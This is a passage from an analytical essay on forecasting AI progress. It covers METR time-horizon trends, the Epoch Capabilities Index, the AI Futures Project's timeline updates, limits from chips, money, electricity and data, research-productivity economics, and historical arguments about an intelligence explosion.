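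Part of that acceleration may come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, when a modest improvement would have produced several doublings of the time horizon.

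But the fast pace has continued beyond it. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. AI went from one hour to 40 in about 21 months, which is 5.3 doublings at about four months each.

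Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how much the doubling time matters. She recounts in Planned Obsolescence that the old seven-month trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. In January she guessed 24 hours, to allow for a possible acceleration, and gave only a 20 per cent chance of a horizon above about 40 hours. The November figure is close to 40 hours, though METR had changed its tasks again by then.

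### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index gives each model a capability rating and each test a difficulty and a slope. A statistical fit sets these values to match all the known scores as closely as possible, assuming that a model scores 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its rating. No model has to take every test. If an old model and a newer one both took an easy test, and the newer one and the newest both took a hard test, the oldest and newest can be compared through the model in between.

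Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a rating of 130 and GPT-5 a rating of 150. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high, or about four months of growth at the earlier rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, which is part of the case that AI is now speeding up AI research.

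The index draws on more kinds of test than METR does, but it is worse for setting a date. At 14 points a year, the best score would reach 200 in the autumn of 2028, but nobody has shown that 200, or any other score, corresponds to human-level AI. METR's measure uses hours of a programmer's time, which at least have a meaning outside the test.

### From a working week to a working year

Suppose AI has a horizon of 10 hours and a forecaster takes a work-year of 2,000 hours as the human level. The gap is 200-fold, or 7.6 doublings. AI would close it in about 31 months if the horizon doubled every four months, or 53 months if it doubled every seven.

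The gap is smaller from METR's latest figure of 40 hours, at 50-fold or 5.6 doublings. The table extends the trend from November 2026 to this threshold and some others, at both METR's latest doubling time and its original one.

| Threshold | Hours | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 167 | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
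| One year | 2,000 | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Three years | 6,000 | 7.2 | January 2029 | February 2031 |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 | 11.0 | March 2030 | April 2033 |

These dates are for 50 per cent success. Requiring 80 per cent success would add two doublings if b is 1, and more if success falls more gradually.

The table also assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. There is still a good argument that the doublings will speed up. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so the later doublings may require fewer new skills. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, an infinite number of doublings would take 36 months in total. AI would reach the one-year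 threshold only about four months earlier than in the table, but it would pass every finite threshold by November 2029.

### What horizon equals a programmer?

At the faster pace alone, the table's dates range from mid-2027 to early 2030, and a forecaster can't tell from the measurements which row to use. METR counts work as a single task only if people can't easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task. If most year-long projects divide into month-long pieces, an AI that can handle month-long tasks could do nearly all of a programmer's work. But even the ability to do year-long tasks might not be enough, because METR's tasks leave out much of what programmers do, such as finding out what their colleagues want.

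The AI Futures Project's target is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80 per cent horizon he thought this required from three years to one. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated doubling time of four months, which he had just shortened from 5.5. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

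Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The model therefore brought his date forward in two ways, by raising the curve and by lowering the threshold. This isn't necessarily double counting, because programmers had begun to use such models for real work, and how much a model with a known horizon can do is reasonable evidence about how long a horizon the job needs. But it makes the threshold depend on impressions, so another impressive model could change it again.

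By August the team had concluded that this was a serious weakness. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It also says people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up, which can lead to vastly different predictions. The team kept time horizons but added AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes those companies' software engineers, as measures.

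Coding uplift became the team's favourite measure. In the simple version of the method, uplift minus one, which is zero when AI doesn't help, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. That takes 21 months, so the method puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

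This threshold is much firmer than the old one. The full model gives 32 instead of 20, and using that number delays the date by less than four months. The present value is now the weak point. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4. With everything else the same, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2030 if the present uplift is 1.04, in May 2029 if it is 1.2, and in September 2027 if it is 4.

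The team found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is only mildly encouraging, because the same three people chose the inputs for each method and knew what dates the other methods gave. Their overall medians still differed by more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80 per cent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The team shortened its forecasts considerably in November.

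### "1000 times as capable"

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) treat the time horizon as a measure of capability itself. They conclude from its seven-month doubling time that AI is becoming more than three times as capable each year and will be "over 1000 times as capable" as today within six years. They expect the AI of 2030 to be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4.

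Their multiplication is right. Six years contain 10.3 periods of seven months, and 2^10.3 is about 1,250. This is the growth in the length of task that AI completes with 80 per cent success. An AI that managed one-hour tasks at the start would manage tasks of seven or eight months of full-time work at the end. Its speed, accuracy, breadth of knowledge and the value of an hour of its work could have grown by any amount or not at all. Similarly, a person who can finish a marathon is not 420 times as fit as one who can only finish a 100-metre race, even though the marathon is 420 times as long.

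The Epoch index would give a very different answer. If the best score rose by 14 points a year, it would go from 174 to 258 in six years, an increase of 48 per cent. That would not mean AI was 1.48 times as capable either, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

The physician and forecaster Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that to say how much better one AI system is than another, we need a scale on which each step represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. No measure of AI has this property. Lewis accepts that test scores can usually rank models, but one more point on a test might reflect a large improvement in ability or a tiny one. For work such as making scientific breakthroughs, succeeding even occasionally would transform the world, and raising the success rate after that would matter much less.

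Lewis is right about "times as capable", and his argument also counts against anyone who calls AI progress exponential without naming the quantity. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of dates. A forecast of when AI will complete year-long tasks depends on the trend in task length continuing, but not on a two-hour task being twice as hard as a one-hour task. O'Neill and colleagues themselves add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, which is a more serious problem for forecasters.

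### When the tests run out

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in their RAND Corporation report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that AI often saturates leading benchmarks within two years of their release, meaning scores get too close to the maximum for the test to separate good models from better ones. Test questions also leak into training data, so a model may have already seen the answers.

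METR's method also suffers from saturation, because finding where success falls to 50 per cent requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 few remained. Planned Obsolescence counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in METR's collection, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. METR put that model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the measurement was.

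Long tasks are also hard to measure. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* notes that the human testers ran out of time after eight hours. METR rated 31 tasks in its January collection at eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. It later warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with that collection. METR added much longer tasks for its November measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the second half of the title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

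As tests run out, the choice of analysis matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake. Correcting it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of older models by less. Changing the tasks has a larger effect. METR's January revision cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

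### Tasks that a computer can mark

METR designed most of its tasks to be self-contained, clearly specified and easy to score automatically. Few jobs are like that. The human testers were also new to each task, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to a day's work by a new contractor, who has to learn things an established employee already knows.

AI may be unusually good at these tasks because companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest where a computer can check the answer. But work that passes the check isn't always good enough for the people who need it. SWE-bench is a popular test of whether AI can fix real software faults, and it checks the fixes automatically. METR found in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would not accept many of the fixes that passed.

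METR's November measurements included some work that requires judgement, such as designing new tests of AI and grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' tests useful, and that the models graded arguments worse than people did. Designing tests is part of AI research, so the first result is direct evidence that AI falls short in the work that many forecasters expect it to take over first.

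How much such gaps delay a forecast depends on whether they are closing. METR's original paper found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. If AI's horizon on messy work is a tenth as long as on tidier work and doubles at the same rate, it is 3.3 doublings behind, which is one year at the current pace.

The writer Ramez Naam argues that the delay is much longer, using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch index and compares them with the horizons on the companies' own work. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models of 1 September, Naam extrapolated a horizon of almost 27 hours, whereas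 OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes and Google's about nine.

Part of this gap probably comes from comparing people who work at different speeds. A task that takes an OpenAI engineer 12 minutes might take METR's contractor an hour or more. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible, which would greatly lower the horizon measured at 80 per cent success. If a fifth of the tasks that employees hand to AI were impossible, no model could exceed 80 per cent, and the measured horizon would be close to zero however good the model was.

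His evidence on growth is harder to dismiss. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend implies. A constant share of impossible tasks wouldn't explain this, because it would shorten the horizon without changing its doubling time. The record covers only four months at one company, and employees may have started giving AI harder work as it improved. But if the difference in growth lasts, the real horizon will fall further behind the measured one every year, and adding a fixed delay to the dates in the table won't correct them.

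### Best performance and dependable performance

A benchmark usually measures how often a model gets the right answer on one try, but someone who relies on the model cares more about whether it will be right every time. A model with a 97 per cent chance of being right on each try will be right five times in a row only 86 per cent of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

The difference can be much larger on long tasks. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 long tasks at least once but only four of them reliably. Unless an employer can check the results and have the model try again until one is right, they can safely hand over only those four.

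Small error rates also compound over the steps of a job. A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and never corrects its mistakes would get through a hundred steps without an error about once in twenty attempts. AI can already finish week-long tasks half the time, so it must correct many of its own mistakes. But a company would need a much higher success rate to replace its programmers with AI.

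### Why forecasters still use it

Despite these problems, the AI Futures Project said in April that METR's trend was the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the trend, quotes the group calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about tenfold a year and takes it as a sign that AGI may be only about three years away, but expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing spending.

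This confidence is reasonable because growth is so fast that even large errors in the level move the date by months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting the people who failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The next table converts this and the other errors into time, at 3.6 months per doubling.

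| Reason the horizon could be wrong | Factor | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical mistake that METR corrected | up to 1.25 | 1 month |
| Leaving out people who failed | 1.28 to 1.47 | 1 to 2 months |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 | 4 months |
| 80 per cent success instead of 50, if b is 1 | 4 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's internal work, by Naam's comparison | 33 | 18 months |
| Google's internal work, by Naam's comparison | 41 | 19 months |

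ErnestScribbler's check kept METR's tasks the same, so it did not test how the choice of tasks affects the growth rate. When METR changed its tasks in January, the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell by a fifth. The check also could not test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the growth rate.

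The time horizon also grew from two seconds to 40 hours in under eight years, a 72,000-fold increase, or 16 doublings. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields it examined, though the horizons differed widely. No other measure of AI ability covers such a wide range in units that people use at work.

This makes the time horizon good evidence about when AI will do long, well-defined software tasks, and weaker evidence about human-level AI, which must also do work that nobody can score. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals instead of seeking a definitive one. As a nearer threshold, they suggest that people who expect human-level AI to take a long time should reconsider their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, one doubling from the November figure, so if METR's trend continues,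 AI will complete projects of that length half the time by about March 2027.

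## Ask whether the causes of growth will last

Every date so far assumes that a past rate of growth will continue, which will happen only if its causes continue. Someone who extends METR's time horizons to 2028 is also predicting that AI companies will keep getting more chips, electricity, money and training data, and that their researchers will keep finding better methods.

### Chips, money, electricity and data

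The computing that companies use to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), though other estimates range from 3.6-fold to fourfold. Cheaper chips explain only about a quarter of the fivefold growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from higher spending, as the cost of a leading training run rose 3.5-fold a year.

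The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly than that, at 2.5-fold a year, so the leading companies can keep their pace only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing every year while the world triples its own, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, their computing can grow only as fast as the world's total.

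They could then keep quadrupling it only if the world built chips and data centres much faster. Spending on these is already close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of world output, and Epoch AI calculates that it would have to more than double annually. Even if it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031 and exceed today's entire world output in 2034. Spending could grow that much only if AI made the economy grow far faster.

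Money may run short sooner. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing by about 70 per cent a year, and the cash from their operations by about 23 per cent. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that spending was on course to exceed that cash around the third quarter of the year. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, had already fallen from about $26 billion a year to $1.2 billion. Companies whose spending exceeds their cash from operations have to borrow, sell shares or slow their spending.

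Analysts expect growth in hyperscalers' capital spending to slow. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying almost flat until 2030. But analysts have lately been far too cautious, and their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expanding its computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

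Supplying AI with electricity is difficult partly because building takes time. AI worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, and the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects slow growth because they take longer. A company that waits for results from one site before building another ten times as large can increase its computing power tenfold a year if building takes one year, but only 3.2-fold a year if it takes two years and 1.8-fold if it takes four.

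So far, builders have partly avoided this by starting the next site early and opening it in stages. The same article expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million for today's largest site. Unless somebody opens a larger site first, the largest site's computing power would still take about 11 months to double, up from seven months since 2024.

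Data may be the tightest limit for the original way of training. If a network ten times larger needs ten times as many examples, as DeepMind found in 2022, the text required grows with the square root of computing. If computing grows fivefold a year, training therefore needs about 2.2 times as much text each year, and the amount people write doesn't grow that fast. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that companies will have used the available natural text by the end of this decade. It also predicts that training computing will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so that matching the gain from about six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years.

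Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more hopeful. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), they suggest that companies may get round the shortage fairly smoothly by training AI on data it generates itself, in simulations or by acting in the real world. But it is hard to see where the new examples would come from in fields where checking the results takes months or depends on taste.

| Input | Recent growth | Nearest likely limit |
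|---|---|---|
| Chips | New capacity up 2.5-fold a year | Leading companies use most of the world's supply by about 2030 |
| Money | Capital spending up about 70% a year | Spending overtakes operating cash flow in late 2026 |
| Electricity | Largest site's power doubles every 10 months | About two years to build a gigawatt site, longer for bigger ones |
| Text | Training needs about 2.2 times as much each year | Natural text runs short by about 2030 |
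| Researchers | About 4% a year across the US economy | The number of people able to do the work, unless AI can do it |

An older estimate gives some idea of how long growth can last. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. If training runs grew fivefold a year from GPT-4's release, companies would reach that size around the end of 2028.

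None of these limits would stop progress immediately. Genewein and colleagues calculate the annual growth of effective computing by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for cheaper chips, 2.5 for larger investments and 3 for methods. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. The next table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take without some of these causes.

| What keeps growing | Growth a year | Years to a thousandfold increase |
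|---|---|---|
| All three causes | 11-fold | 2.9 |
| Methods, with computing limited to the growth in chip supply | 7.5-fold | 3.4 |
| Methods and cheaper chips, with spending flat | 4.5-fold | 4.6 |
| Cheaper chips alone | 1.5-fold | 17 |

If spending stopped growing tomorrow, the thousandfold increase would come less than two years late, or 14 years late if methods also stopped improving. A freeze in spending would probably slow the improvement of methods too, because researchers need computing to test new ones. Still, the forecast depends at least as much on new ideas as on more chips.

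### Why steady progress takes more and more research

Economists commonly describe the supply of ideas with this equation:

growth rate of technology = k × R^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much growth increases with research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number multiplies growth by only about 1.4, perhaps because many researchers make the same discoveries. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress gets as technology improves. If β is zero, it gets no harder, and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing exponentially forever.

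If β is above zero, the same researchers produce slower and slower growth. To keep growth steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that

growth rate of research effort = (β ÷ λ) × growth rate of technology.

Exponential progress then requires exponentially growing effort.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether β is zero. They divided a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it to get research productivity, which would stay constant if β were zero. To measure effort, they divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

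The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or 35 per cent growth a year. Over the same period, research effort by 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers rose 18-fold. Growth was no faster at the end, so growth per researcher had fallen to about one-eighteenth of its starting level, a decline of 6.8 per cent a year. The 18-fold figure ranges from 8 to 26 depending on how the industry's spending is counted, and it reaches 347 for Intel alone.

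With λ at 1, these figures make β about 0.19 (6.8 divided by 35), so each doubling of transistors made the next one about 14 per cent harder. If chip firms had held their research effort constant from 2014, the growth rate would have taken about 15 years to halve, and transistor counts would have doubled about five times in those years instead of seven.

Research productivity in the American economy as a whole has fallen by 5.1 per cent a year, a little more slowly than in chips. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed by somewhat less than half, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. But the economy's technology also improves far more slowly than chips do. If it improves by about 1.5 per cent a year, β is more than 3, and each doubling of technology makes further growth roughly ten times harder. By this measure, ideas have become harder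 to find unusually slowly in chips. Research productivity fell so far there because the firms made so much progress.

Research productivity has fallen across the whole economy, even counting new product lines, so inventing new lines, as when electricity followed steam, has not made up for research getting harder within each one. Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual products, in case the decline came from researchers spreading themselves over more of them. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85 per cent of the firms they studied. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied the same method to China and Germany in 2020 and found declines there too.

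The value of λ affects how much research productivity falls, but not whether it falls. With λ at 0.75, the 18-fold rise in chip research counts as a ninefold rise in useful effort, and research productivity still falls by a factor of nine.

A deeper difficulty is that Bloom and colleagues count a flow of ideas as constant if it raises technology by a constant percentage. Suppose a fixed team of plant breeders adds the same number of bushels to the wheat harvest every year. The percentage increase falls as the harvest grows, so by this measure the team's research productivity falls too. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Forecasters need an answer to that question because most of the curves in this field are exponential.

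The surge in mathematics in 2026 is compatible with ideas getting harder to find. In djbinder's count, people and AI systems solved major problems at 16 times the record pace. There were certainly not 16 times as many mathematicians, but AI systems did much of the work, so R should include them along with the people. If λ is 1 and the problems were no easier than before, effective research effort in mathematics rose at least 16-fold within a year, nearly as much as the chip industry's effort rose in four decades. The surge also shows that research effort can now grow faster than anyone could have increased it by hiring.

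### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar argument about the brain in their 2011 essay "The Singularity Isn't Near", which AI Impacts summarizes in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating brains, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Neuroscience would have to speed up enormously to understand the brain by 2045, and Allen and Greaves thought it was more likely to slow down.

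Allen and Greaves's reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge, and their theories have to become more complicated. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves added that important breakthroughs come irregularly and "don't arrive when predicted". The regular pace of Moore's law therefore can't be used to predict when they will come.

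Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He argued that individual projects are unpredictable but the sum of many can be regular, just as a gas behaves predictably although its molecules don't. He also argued that the brain's design can't hold more information than the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, because the brain repeats the same patterns many times. Finally, he said that IBM's Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had acquired its knowledge by reading some 200 million pages, without programmers entering it all by hand.

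The point about the genome is weaker than it sounds, since a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. Neuroscientists are still far from a detailed account of the human brain, so the complexity brake that Allen and Greaves described seems real in that field. But they also wrote, wrongly, that nobody could create the software without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. Engineers had no such understanding of brains or of the networks they trained, yet those networks now prove famous theorems. Kurzweil's remark about Watson was a better guide to what followed than his hopes for copying the brain.

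Scott Aaronson had been more pessimistic still in *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post. He doubted that technological trends would continue until they reached physical limits, and guessed that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away because researchers couldn't yet answer much easier questions that they would have to settle first. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible even when it was five years away.

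Yudkowsky's reply also counters the complexity brake argument. If breakthroughs are unpredictable, a forecaster should spread the date over a wider range, including early dates. Aaronson had allowed for surprises, and in 2026 he wrote about one, OpenAI's release of results on 372 open problems.

### Linear progress from exponential effort

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet tried to model diminishing returns in science. He accepted that the number of scientists and the power of their computers had grown exponentially, but he thought that knowledge had grown only linearly. People did not understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940. He thought knowledge grew more slowly because the first people in a field make the easy, important discoveries, and everyone after them has to work harder to make less important ones.

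Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one at a time, and each chose the set of remaining discoveries with the greatest total importance that 100 units of effort could cover. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher scored 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. He concluded that discovery gets exponentially harder, and that exponentially growing resources only offset this, leaving progress linear.

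But these scores don't fall exponentially. An exponential decline would lower each score by the same proportion, but the second researcher scores 61 per cent less than the first and the third only 21 per cent less than the second. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 grow roughly as the square root of the number of researchers. If that number doubled every 15 years, total progress in the simulated field would also grow exponentially, doubling about every 30 years, until the researchers had made most of the available discoveries.

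Chollet's broader claim, that exponential effort produces linear progress, is harder to settle because it depends on the unit used to measure progress. Epoch AI's index of AI ability fits the claim, having risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024 while training compute grew exponentially. But METR's time horizon grew exponentially over the same period. Transistors have the same ambiguity, since their number grows exponentially while the number of doublings grows linearly. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability will grow linearly or exponentially with effective compute, or somewhere in between.

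The index also rose by only 6 points a year for models that don't reason through a problem before answering. Chollet's model allows for such a jump, because he thought a new paradigm opens up a fresh supply of discoveries. But he expected the paradigms themselves to add up at a linear pace, which is hard to reconcile with the 2026 surge in solved mathematics problems. A count of solved problems is as close to a linear scale as science has.

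Chollet agrees with Bloom and colleagues that progress slows when effort stops growing, and for dating a forecast this matters more than their differences. A date extrapolated from a period of rapidly growing budgets will then be too early. Chollet applied the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself and concluded that it would stagnate. That conclusion depends on how much of the growing effort AI can supply on its own.

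### Slowing down on purpose

Growth also depends on people choosing to pursue it. Chip firms often treated the next doubling of transistors as a target and paid for the research to meet it. AI companies and governments can choose a slower target. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that exponential growth in all the main inputs could continue until 2030, and listed tight regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons it might not.

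The shortest current forecasts do not account for a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. A forecast without that condition has to include the chance of a slowdown. Suppose the chance of such AI by the end of 2027 is 60 per cent without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one. If the chance of a slowdown is one in four, the overall chance is 50 per cent.

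The size of a slowdown matters as much as its likelihood. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research into more capable AI. In December, the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

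That is about 6 per cent of the six weeks. A loss this small is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and the run that starts in January can use methods that weren't ready in November. Other companies can also carry on. A forecaster would therefore have been almost exactly right to ignore the news, and moving a date back by six weeks would have been an overreaction.

An agreement among the leading companies could have a much larger effect. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to define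 the limits.

The proposal faces the familiar problem of choosing a measure. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's perplexity figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to work together. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Companies held to a perplexity limit would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

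If the companies agreed on a measure and kept to it, AI ability would rise in steps, staying flat at each limit until the safeguards were ready. The date of each step would depend on how quickly safety research advances, which the growth rates for chips, money and computing don't measure.

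## Add feedback to get from human level to superintelligence

Most forecasters who expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI think progress will speed up sharply once AI can do research too. People have done most of the research behind the curves so far, and companies can find and train only so many researchers. But a company can double its number of AI researchers by running twice as many copies. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective computing grows tenfold a year for another decade, then for every copy of an AI that companies can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

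### Good, Kurzweil and Chalmers

I. J. Good published the argument in 1965 in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

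Good's argument for the first round of improvement is hard to fault. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, a machine better than people at design should be able to improve on it. But Good didn't say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If the improvements shrink, or each takes longer than the last, machines can keep getting better forever without an explosion.

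In Kurzweil's version, the feedback acts on the speed of thought. His 2005 question-and-answer essay imagined a thousand scientists who think a thousand times faster than today's, so that a calendar year is like a millennium to them. They would use some of that time to make themselves faster still. Once they were a million times faster, he wrote, an hour would bring a century of progress. The arithmetic is right, since a million hours is 114 years. But progress would be that fast only if everything else in research sped up along with thinking, and a chip factory takes years to build however fast its designers think.

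Without such delays, the process would finish soon. Suppose designers need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so all the doublings together take four years. This is hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with first discussing it in connection with self-improving AI, in 1985.

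The philosopher David Chalmers made the premises explicit in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He used "AI" for machines at human level, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
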